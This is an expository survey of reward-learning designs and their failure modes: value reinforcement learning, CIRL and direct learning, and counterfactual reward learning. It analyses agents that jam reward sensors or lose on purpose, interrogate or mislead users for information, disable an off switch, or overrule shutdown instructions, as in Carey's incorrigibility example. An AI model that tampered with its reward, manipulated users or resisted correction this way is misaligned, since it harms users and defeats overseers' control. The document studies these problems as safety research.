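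If C is badly wrong, the test can give the opposite of the intended result. Suppose B still expects an honest loss to bring −1 with probability 2/3, but the designer has swapped the prior weights, putting 1/3 on u₁ and 2/3 on u₂. An honest loss now fails the test, and a loss with the sign reversed passes. The agent values the reversed loss at 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, so it loses on purpose with a reversed sensor, which the constraint allows. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much B and C can differ before the results fail, and what to do if no prior over the chosen candidates matches B.

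Requiring exact agreement also severely restricts actions. An action with a one-in-a-million risk of a fault that jams the sensor at 1 isn't consistency-preserving, because it could lead to a state where agreement fails. Almost anything a physical robot does carries some risk of this kind. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold on average over the states an action might lead to, rather than in each one.

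The shorter route to Theorem 14 answers part of this question. It needs only the overall probabilities of the rewards to match, so the value still reduces to the same formula, provided that some candidate can explain every reward. But the averaged condition does not protect the learning. For example, an action might lead to a lost position with the sensor jammed at 1 with probability 1/3 and at −1 with probability 2/3. The rewards have the overall probabilities that C implies, so the action meets the condition, and its value is −1/3, the same as for an honest loss. The agent then becomes certain of u₁ or u₂ for reasons that have nothing to do with the principal, much as when Armstrong's robot rewires people at random.

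### More than one action

The theorem covers an agent that acts once. An agent that acts repeatedly should use what it has learned, and the VRL value function does this by scoring outcomes with the beliefs the agent will hold later. Everitt and Hutter explain why the agent should not instead maximise the formula in Theorem 14 at each step, with C replaced by its latest beliefs. Its goal would then change slightly at every step. Each version of the agent would want its successors to share its own goal, so it would avoid learning, or even remove its ability to learn. Scoring with later beliefs avoids this conflict, and the constraint is there to prevent the agent from exploiting that scoring.

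In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter carry the idea over to longer episodes as a corruption test. The agent has a reward model that updates its own probabilities P̂ in a Bayesian way but may be naive, for instance by trusting all data. The agent's own beliefs, P, are better informed about how the data will come about. A policy π passes if, for every reward function R,

P̂(R | data so far) = Σ_{future data} P(future data | π) · P̂(R | data so far and future data)

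The left side is the probability the reward model assigns now, and the right side is the probability the agent expects it to assign later. Here P and P̂ correspond to B and C.

The chess swap passes this test, just as it satisfies unriggability. Everitt and Hutter's theorem uses a stricter condition, under which the equation must hold separately for every sequence of actions and observations. That condition excludes swapping, but it also excludes keeping if the agent observes the coin, because once the coin has landed heads, the reward model is sure to move from one half to certainty. The theorem compares only policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities and differ just in the data they send to the reward model. It shows that the agent is indifferent between them.

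Everitt and Hutter worry that sometimes no policy will pass the test. For example, the child under ξ3 knows both parents' answers beforehand. If its reward model starts at 50–50, either answer is sure to move the model in a direction the child foresees, so asking either parent fails the test. Asking would also fail if both parents were going to give the same truthful answer and the child had already guessed it. The better the agent is at predicting its reward model, the fewer ways there are to teach the model. The 2016 paper sets this problem aside by assuming that a CP action exists.

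Planning over many steps is also hard to approximate. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, an agent that judges its actions by looking only N steps ahead has an incentive to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on, because it currently assigns no value to anything beyond the original horizon. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a general class of utility functions over whole histories, and optimal policies for them, in the setting of AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner. A sequential VRL agent would need an objective of this kind and a workable constraint on how it gathers evidence.

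### When the reward signal is itself a candidate goal

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent which predicts and maximises its reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Designers can solve it by having the agent evaluate plans with its current utility function, instead of predicting what the evaluating mechanism will report after the plan is carried out. The agent then has no incentive to alter the mechanism. The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to what people want. The agent then needs some definition of how much a person likes a plan, and Demski notes that the agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition measures.

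VRL is an attempt at the hard problem, since its agent must learn the utility function through a channel it can corrupt. Theorem 14 rules out an incentive to corrupt the channel in order to shift belief from one candidate utility function to another, but it doesn't settle which candidates the designer should allow.

In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter discuss utility functions that directly promote delusion, such as one that scores a state by the reward the agent observes there. They call the resulting behaviour direct wireheading, because faking the signal is the agent's goal rather than a way to fake evidence for an easier one. The problem can't arise if every candidate utility function depends only on the inner state, but to ensure that, a designer would have to know which parts of the agent's representation describe its sensors. They suggest it might be enough if the sensors make up only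 a small part of what each candidate scores, or if the candidates that promote delusion have very little prior weight.

The CP test itself gives some protection here. A state with the sensor jammed at 1 passes only if every candidate utility function with any weight gives that state a utility of 1, so one remaining candidate that gives it a lower utility is enough to block it. This protection can fail because a candidate that values the observed reward fits every observation, whatever the sensor is doing. If the designer has left the true utility function off the list, further rewards can rule out the ordinary candidates until only this one remains. Jamming the sensor at 1 then passes the test and has the maximum value.

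Demski finds the same difficulty in a system that learns from labelled examples. Suppose people teach it to build bridges by labelling situations as successful bridge-building or not. The hypothesis that the goal is a physical bridge fits the labels, but the hypothesis that the goal is whatever people label as a bridge will always fit at least as well. Adding examples of trickery, such as a video of a bridge playing in front of the camera, doesn't help, because people label those examples too. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes the same point about rewards in general. An agent that receives a large reward for something may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

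Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a related limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Suppose all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any state can distort them in any way. Then every possible world has a counterpart in which the true reward is 1 minus the original, and the distortion differs so that the agent observes the same thing in both. A policy that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other. As a result, any policy's worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall in true reward against an agent that knows the world, is at least half that of the worst policy. In their example, a robot gets the maximum reward reading when it stands in the shower. It can't tell whether that reading is false and it should be baking cakes, or the cake readings are false and it should stay in the shower. The reversed sensor with equal priors is a small case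 of the same symmetry.

Everitt and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that some states are safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have made sure the reward is genuine, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. The two clean states in the VRL experiment serve the same purpose. But Everitt and colleagues also show that even with such assumptions, Bayesian agents that try to correct for a corrupt reward signal can come close to the maximum regret.

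Demski's proposed remedy is for the system to ask people to judge its hypotheses as well as its results, for example by classifying made-up cases. A case might describe a world with a bridge but nobody to label it, where the intended goal and "whatever people labelled" give different answers. People could judge such cases only if the system could explain its learned model of the world to them, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

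## Inferring the intended reward from human data

A value reinforcement learner treats the reward it observes as accurate, and the CP constraint stops it from exploiting this. Direct learning is a similar design that needs no such constraint. The agent's goal is the user's intended reward function, R\*, which is fixed but unknown. The agent treats whatever the user provides, such as demonstrations, comparisons or spoken instructions, as evidence about R\*, and takes into account how that evidence was produced. Everitt and Hutter describe the design in their 2019 paper, which they revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna.

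If the agent takes action a in state s and then receives data D, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(R\* | D, s, a) ∝ P(D | R\*, s, a) · P(R\*)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the data given the intended reward function and the circumstances. Under a good likelihood, the answer to a leading question, such as the one about paper clips, is equally probable for every R\*, so the agent learns nothing about R\* from it. Since R\* is part of the environment, the learning process is uninfluenceable.

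Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, a human and a robot play a game with a shared reward function that only the human knows, and the robot uses the human's actions as data about it. Later papers call this an assistance game. Everitt and Hutter classify CIRL as a form of direct learning.

### The motive that remains

A direct learner can't change R\*, but it might still interfere with the data. Everitt and Hutter make three assumptions about the data:

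- They are private to the agent, so they affect later states of the world only through what the agent does.
- They carry no information about how the world will change, because R\* has no direct effect on the states.
- Rewards don't depend on them.

Every chain of arrows from the data to a reward then passes through the agent's own later actions. The data can therefore raise the reward only by helping the agent choose those actions, and they are informative only about R\*. Claim 4 follows from this. It states that the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have for the data is to make them more informative of the intended reward function.

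Everyday situations can violate these assumptions. A user who wants diamonds may fetch some, in which case R\* affects the state. If other people read the user's messages and act on them, the data aren't private. The claim also covers only the data, so the agent that frightens its teacher into baking more cakes still has a motive to do so.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the design in a gridworld where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward per rock and per diamond. At the start, the settings mistakenly reward rocks. When the robot visits the user, the user corrects them to reward diamonds and penalize rocks. The robot can also flip either setting by standing on it. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and collects everything. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and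 then gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by flipping the settings, because they don't define its goal.

### What a wish for information permits

Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. For example, suppose the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering the right one and −10 for the wrong one. A polite question gets a correct answer 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. An interrogation gets a correct answer 99% of the time, so its expected reward is 9.8. The robot therefore interrogates the user unless the reward functions it considers possible subtract more than 3.8, on average, for the user's distress. Claim 4 does not prevent this, because interrogation does make the data more informative.

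The agent may also mislead the user to learn more about their preferences. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) gives the example of a user choosing between two computers for a job. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so if the display were accurate, the user's choice would reveal only which brand they prefer. The assistant can alter the display to make one look like a graphics machine, see which one the user picks, and use what it learns to schedule later jobs without asking the user.

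Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies involves either such interference or a human who gives up immediate reward to send a signal. If the human and the assistant can exchange messages freely, at least one optimal pair involves neither. They note that asking the user before each of many decisions would be cumbersome in practice.

Emmons and colleagues also find that an assistant can have a reason, unrelated to learning preferences, to withhold information. In their example, a user must choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better, so a user who reads the summary values that option at 4. The user chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to its apparent value,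 so mistakes are more likely when the options seem close. With the summary, the user picks correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user picks correctly only 73% of the time when the better option is worth 1, which lowers the average to 3.86, so an assistant acting in the user's interests hides the manual.

An agent that values human correction only as information may do without it once it has another source. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot unsure of its goal leaves its off switch working because the human's decision is informative. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats their caveat that if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide whether to stop.

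### A likelihood that the agent cannot learn

An agent can improve its model of the physical world by comparing predictions with results, but it can't improve the likelihood this way because it never observes R\*. Suppose a panel that is meant to report what the user wants always reads "rocks". As with the reward reading in the shower, the agent can't tell from more readings whether the panel is correct or reports the opposite. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the designer has to supply the likelihood.

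When the data consist of human actions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that the human is Boltzmann-rational. This means that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the human and β measures how reliably the human picks good actions. The assumption describes a person pursuing the task, but Everitt and Hutter point out that data the agent has tampered with need not look like anyone's rational behaviour.

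The panel example shows the effect of a wrong likelihood. The user wants diamonds, and the robot initially considers diamonds and rocks equally likely. The designer's likelihood treats each panel reading as an independent report that is correct with probability 0.9. But the robot has knocked the panel, which now reads "rocks" whatever the user wants. The robot reads it twice, and then the user says "diamonds". The designer's likelihood and the correct one both treat spoken corrections as 90% reliable.

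| Evidence so far | Odds of rocks to diamonds, designer's likelihood | Odds of rocks to diamonds, correct likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| panel reads "rocks" | 9 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| panel reads "rocks" again | 81 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| user says "diamonds" | 9 : 1 | 1 : 9 |

With the correct likelihood, the stuck readings have probability 1 under both goals and so don't affect the robot's beliefs, and one correction is enough to make it 90% sure of diamonds. With the designer's likelihood, the robot weighs the same correction properly but remains 90% sure of rocks. The user would have to repeat the correction twice more to reach the right odds, and each further glance at the panel would undo one repetition. If the designer had also treated spoken remarks as noise, no number of corrections would have worked.

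Like the robot whose prior ruled out any effect of its phrasing, this robot still has an uninfluenceable learning process, but it can't tell that the knock mattered.

### When the robot overrules a correction

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a larger mistake, a wrong sign in the robot's reward function. A number θ, which only the human knows, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action gives 1. With 10% probability, the programmers have mistakenly given the robot the formula 2 + 52θ. Under that formula the risky action is always worth at least 2, so the faulty robot takes it whatever the human recommends. The robot is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. No outcome gives more than 2, so the expected reward is negative whatever the human does.

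Adding a shutdown instruction, worth 0, doesn't help. The robot's formula implies that stopping is a mistake for either value of θ, so the robot can only attribute the instruction to human error. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the instruction, the human can recommend the safe action and then shut down any robot that doesn't take it, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can avoid the state in which the instruction works.

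Earlier theorems showed that a robot does no harm, on average, by disobeying its orders. Carey explains that these theorems assume the robot has the correct posterior, which it may not have if its reward function or prior is faulty. People want a shutdown button for when other precautions have failed, so Carey argues that it should depend on one small, verified module rather than on all of the robot's beliefs being correct. Everitt and Hutter suggest a different safeguard, which is to make the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to resist a user who replaces a faulty process.

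A robot can be uncorrectable for a while even without a programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a human and a robot building a shape from four blocks. With two blocks stacked, each player places one more. Shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and places a block at the side. Someone working alone would have to do that for A, but for B could equally well start with either block. The standard likelihood therefore gives the move probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B, for a perfectly rational human. If the robot's prior for A is b, its posterior is

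b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This exceeds one half only if b is above 1/3. So a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of B builds B, and the human can't prevent it, because placing a block on top also leads to B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace the likelihood with one in which the human chooses moves partly to inform the robot. A side block then signals A and a top block signals B, so after a side block the posterior for A goes to 1 from any starting belief. With b = 0.2, the original likelihood gives a posterior of 1/3 for the same block. Earlier critics worried that this approach depends more on the human behaving as assumed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to the human in any case. That is a good reason to prefer it, though a user who places the side block casually while wanting B will now get A.

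### Why behaviour doesn't determine preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer the likelihood and the reward function together without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, such as one that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Even an observer who could predict every action perfectly would therefore know nothing about R.

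The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R), and find that these explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person has no preferences and just follows the policy.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and hates doing exactly what they do.

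Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given also leaves behaviour unchanged, and makes the program barely longer. So a user who carefully collects diamonds may love them, or may hate them and consistently fail to avoid them, and simplicity doesn't favor either explanation.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since an odd enough language can make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Yet people often agree when they judge one another's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as rational, and that a machine would need some of these too.

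A designer could accept this and supply a roughly correct model of human behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) develops a framework for determining when such a model is good enough, assuming unlimited data. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very small errors in the model can lead to very wrong reward functions. An error in β is harmless because it doesn't change how the inferred function ranks policies, but an error in the discount rate γ, the factor by which a person values each later step less than the one before, can be serious however small it is.

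To see why, take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For a person with discount rate γ, the additions cancel from step to step, leaving −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The person's behaviour doesn't change, so the data can't reveal whether Φ is there. With a slightly different rate γ′, the sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′) · Σ_t γ′^t · Φ(s_{t+1})

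The difference γ − γ′ may be tiny, but Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the last term can outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world. These are worst cases over all reward functions. A designer could exclude the reward functions that cause this problem, but would have to be sure that R\* isn't one of them.

Recent work aims for weaker goals that are still achievable. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a fixed pair of strategies may supply too few equations to recover a player's exact reward function, and aims instead for one that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor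 choices shrinks to zero, it can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest action, but no method is guaranteed to recover the reward function. For example, someone who always picks the best film shows which one is best, but not by how much. If the observer knows that the person instead becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, it can recover the reward function, up to a constant, from how often they choose each option, because their mistakes then show how strongly they prefer one option to another.

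*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from tasks whose rewards are already known. This replaces some of the designer's guesswork with data, but it works only if people behave similarly on tasks whose rewards are unknown, and it covers tampering only if the known tasks include it. Everitt and Hutter's other uninfluenceable design avoids specifying a likelihood for R\* by defining the goal as the reward function people would have given the agent if it had followed a default policy.

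## Rewards defined by what a default policy would have led to

Suppose an owner tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows this instruction properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the contents of the envelope are already fixed and the agent can only discover them. If the owner instead tells it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself. Armstrong and colleagues add a third instruction, which is to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

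The same method works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. The agent is free to act differently. Armstrong and colleagues regard the counterfactual oracle, a kind of question-answering system, as a version of this design.

### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

Take any learning process ρ, however riggable, and any default policy π. Armstrong and colleagues use them to define a rule η_π, which gives each environment μ a distribution over reward functions:

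P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) · P(R | h_n, ρ)

The first factor is the probability of a complete history if the agent follows the default policy in μ. The second is the probability that the original process assigns to R after that history. Summing their product over all complete histories gives the probability that the default policy would have led the agent to learn R in μ. For each environment, these probabilities add up to 1 across the reward functions, so η_π is the kind of rule that Definition 2 requires.

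The formula in that definition turns η_π into a new learning process, ρ_π:

P(R | h_n, ρ_π) = Σ_μ P(R | η_π, μ) · P(μ | h_n, ξ)

The new process is therefore uninfluenceable for ξ, whatever ρ is. The agent's actual actions and observations now enter only through the last factor, as evidence about the environment.

The algebraic repair also starts from a default policy and gives the agent the same initial average reward function as ρ_π. But in the earlier example, where the mother is the default and says "banker" with probability 0.6, a child who asked the father could end up with a negative weight on R_D under the algebraic repair. Under ρ_π, if the parents answer independently, the father's answer gives no information about what the mother would have said, so the child stays at 0.6R_B + 0.4R_D. Negative weights can't arise under ρ_π because it gives probability only to reward functions the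 agent could have learned under ρ.

### The parents and the chess game

In the career example, ρ sets the reward according to the answer of whichever parent the child asks. The table shows what η_π assigns to each environment under three possible defaults.

| Environment | Default: ask the mother | Default: ask the father | Default: toss a coin to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | R_B | R_B | R_B |
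| μ_BD | R_B | R_D | R_B or R_D, 1/2 each |
| μ_DB | R_D | R_B | R_B or R_D, 1/2 each |
| μ_DD | R_D | R_D | R_D |

If the default policy is to ask the mother, the right career is the one she would name. Under ξ3 the child knows that she would say "banker", so its reward function is R_B from the start. In the version where the child loses 1 point for asking her, the riggable child asked her anyway to learn R_B, and scored 9. The counterfactual child asks the father, hears "doctor", and still scores 10 by R_B.

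Under ξ2, the father's answer is useless to this child. If he says "banker", μ_BB and μ_DB remain equally likely, and the mother would say "banker" in only one of them. Under ξ1, his answer is enough to identify the reward, because the parents always agree. With the coin toss as the default, even the mother's answer leaves some doubt under ξ2. If she says "banker", R_B has a probability of 3/4, because its probability is 1 in μ_BB and 1/2 in μ_BD.

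The construction depends on these environments specifying each parent's answer in advance. Suppose the child considers only one environment possible, in which the mother picks her answer at random and says "banker" with probability 0.6. Then η_π gives R_B a probability of 0.6 in that environment, and ρ_π does the same after every history. The child could follow the default policy exactly, hear "doctor", and still consider "banker" the more likely career. To avoid this, the designer has to list each possible outcome of the mother's choice as a separate environment.

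The construction also fixes the chess game, which the algebraic repair left unchanged. Let "keep" be the default. If the coin lands heads, keeping would have led to R_White, so the agent has R_White whether or not it swaps. Swapping no longer achieves anything, and the agent plays to win.

### A gridworld with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a gridworld of four columns and three rows. The agent starts in the middle row, in the second square from the left. The father is one square to the west, and the mother is two squares to the east. Money lies directly north of the start, and a stethoscope directly south. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall, so it can't collect an object first and justify it afterwards,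 as the pizza robot did. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its reward function. Until then, the agent gives equal weight to R_B and R_D.

The environment has 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three beliefs (sure of R_B, sure of R_D, or evenly split). Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up, at most ten turns per episode and a 10% exploration rate. The standard agent used ρ, and the counterfactual agent used ρ_π with a default policy of three moves east, which takes the agent to the mother and then into the wall. The reward function that the mother would name therefore counts as the correct one, and the table's "true reward" is calculated with it.

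| Prior | Standard agent | Value it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (ξ3) | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both certain to say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four environments equally likely (ξ2) | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother, follows her answer | 5.0 |
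| Parents agree (ξ1) | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 |

Under ξ3, the standard agent takes two turns to reach the mother and three more to reach the money, which gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If it went straight to the money without an answer, it would still be evenly split between the two reward functions and would value that route at only ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so it goes straight to the money in one turn and gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The detour gives the standard agent no information and lowers its score by 0.4 points under both reward functions.

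If both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent has a reason not to ask. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three turns and is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the agent doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and values the money at 4.9, so it takes the money. This takes one turn and earns −0.1 under R_D. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

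Under ξ2, asking the father and acting on his answer takes three turns. The standard agent expects a reward of 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. But the mother's answer is the correct one, and the parents disagree half the time. When they do, the agent fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its true reward averages ¼ × 9.7 + ¼ × 0.7 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes five turns to ask the mother and act on her answer, so it gets 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. Under ξ1, the father's answer reveals the mother's, so both agents take the shorter walk to the father and average 5.2.

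Under ξ2, asking is worth 5.0 to the counterfactual agent and going straight to the money is worth 4.9, so it only just prefers to ask. If the mother stood one square further away, the walk would take two more turns and asking would be worth only 4.8, so this agent wouldn't ask either. It would decide against asking because of the longer walk, whereas the standard agent in the second row doesn't ask because it can already predict the answer and doesn't want it.

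The comparison also depends on which parent's answer counts as correct. If the default policy were to ask the father instead, both agents would get the same true reward, 5.2, under ξ2. Under ξ3, the standard agent would still ask the mother and take the money, getting a true reward of −0.5, while the counterfactual agent would fetch the stethoscope and get 0.9. The experiment doesn't test which parent gives better advice. Armstrong and colleagues also gave the counterfactual agent its prior over the parents' answers, so it didn't have to work out what the default policy would have led to.

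### What the agent has to know about causes

Everitt and Hutter analyse this design with a diagram that shows most variables twice, once as they actually turn out and once as the agent predicts they would have under the default policy. Rewards depend on the actual states and the counterfactual reward function. Under much the same assumptions as for direct learning, an actual update can raise the reward only by helping the agent choose its later actions. According to their Claim 5, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. As with direct learning, this doesn't rule out unpleasant ways of getting information.

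In the world of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and Hutter use a default policy that walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user changes the settings can predict that, under this policy, the user would have corrected those settings to reward diamonds. It can therefore start gathering diamonds without visiting the user, whereas a direct learner has to go to the user and ask.

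The designer also doesn't have to specify a likelihood, which a direct learner can't learn for itself. A counterfactual agent only has to predict how people would change its settings, and it can watch them do that. Everitt and Hutter require that the updates come from causal mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. If the agent has frightened a user, the user may no longer respond as they would have under the default policy, and the agent must then model the fright as well.

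In the chess game, a wrong causal model can make the agent lose on purpose. An agent with the earlier prior believes that keeping and swapping always lead to opposite results of the toss. If it swaps and sees tails, it concludes that keeping would have led to heads, and therefore to R_White. It now has the black pieces but is rewarded if White wins. The agent may not discover such a mistake from experience, just as a child who asks only one parent can't tell ξ1 from ξ2.

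Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a more general approach that includes counterfactual reward learning as a special case. They divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, such as the reward function or a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to write a reward and easy to do harm. Their agent maximises only the effect of its actions that doesn't pass through the delicate part. For that part, the designer substitutes what would have happened by default. This leads to a related problem, because beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the agent's objective. The objective combines states that follow from the agent's real action with a reward function that follows from a different action, and nobody can observe both in the same run. Further assumptions about chance can make it possible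 to determine the objective, but designers can ensure that those assumptions hold only in a simulator.

### Estimating feedback that nobody gave

Recommender systems allow a partial test because they record what they showed people and what people chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimated how users' tastes would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. They trained a model on 7,500 records of ten choices each by simulated users of other recommenders. The model had no data from a random recommender, but the drift in tastes it predicted under one looked similar to the actual drift.

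They then trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement alone, and another to score well by three sets of tastes at once: the tastes users actually developed, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The table gives total engagement measured by each set of tastes, along with the learned model's estimates.

| Tastes used for scoring | Engagement only: actual | Engagement only: estimated | All three: actual | All three: estimated |
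|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |

The model ranks the two recommenders correctly overall. Its worst error is in how well the first recommender serves its users' counterfactual tastes, which it scores at 2.05 when the correct score is −1.09. A designer who relied on this estimate would have thought that the recommender still served those tastes moderately well. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the recommender that changes users' tastes most, which is where a designer most needs them. Carroll and colleagues could measure the error only because they had programmed the users. They also built the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting tastes, and they gave the model a formula for how people choose items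 given their tastes. For real users, a designer would have to guess that formula.

More recently, *AlignUSER* (2026) describes using a language model to simulate users for testing recommenders. During training, the model compares a person's recorded choice with alternatives it judges plausible, and explains why the person's choice was better. Such a simulator could help predict how people would respond to a default policy that nobody has run. But the training treats recorded choices as correct, including any that an earlier recommender steered people towards.

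*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) applies a counterfactual baseline to a language model's answers instead of its goals. Language models often give in to a confident user even when their internal belief hasn't changed. The paper's method needs no further training and uses as its baseline what the same model would report in a context without the pressure. That context serves as the default policy. The model should still respond to real evidence, so the paper's benchmark presents the same user disagreement as evidence in some cases and as mere pressure in others, varying only how reliable the user is said to be. A counterfactual reward learner has no comparable reason to adopt new feedback just because it is sound.

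### Choosing the default policy

With this construction, the designer, rather than the child, chooses which parent's answer counts. Under ξ3, the child becomes a banker if the designer makes the mother the default, and a doctor if the designer makes the father the default. Both processes are uninfluenceable, so uninfluenceability gives no basis for choosing between them.

A default policy can also produce bad feedback. If the policy is to ask the supervisor the leading question about paper clips and pencils, the robot's reward function is "make paper clips" in every environment. The robot will keep this goal even if it later asks the neutral question and the supervisor answers "pencils". Everitt and Hutter intend the default policy to have minimal influence on the feedback, so that the feedback indicates what a person wants when nobody has manipulated them. The designer has to establish that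 a policy has this minimal influence.

Leaving the agent switched off may not produce useful feedback, though it seems the most neutral default. Owners who hadn't turned the agent on might have put nothing in the envelope, or asked a person to do the job. Defining "off" by conditioning on a rare accident, such as a faulty relay, also creates a technical problem. In a comment on *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015), Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. For example, suppose the relay fails once in a billion times, and the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to somebody staging a failure as a test. Given an apparent failure, a test is then a thousand times more likely than a real fault, so the agent will pursue whatever people would write during a test. The rule η_π avoids this problem because it replaces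 the agent's policy within each environment and doesn't treat the replacement as evidence about which environment is real.

A designer could instead choose a default policy that asks the person many questions, perhaps a thousand. The agent never has to carry out this policy, so the questions take up nobody's time. However, the agent must predict answers that nobody has given. If the questions would have worn the person down, the agent must predict the answers they would have given when tired, and base its reward on those.

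Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted default policy the most principled approach. For cases where designers can't simulate the world well enough, they suggest two cruder substitutes: using a rule for how the delicate part of the world usually changes, or holding that part at its initial value. In a simulated recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them, all three methods slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Simulating a default of random recommendations did marginally better than the substitutes. Tastes still drifted under every method, because in this simulation even random recommendations change them.

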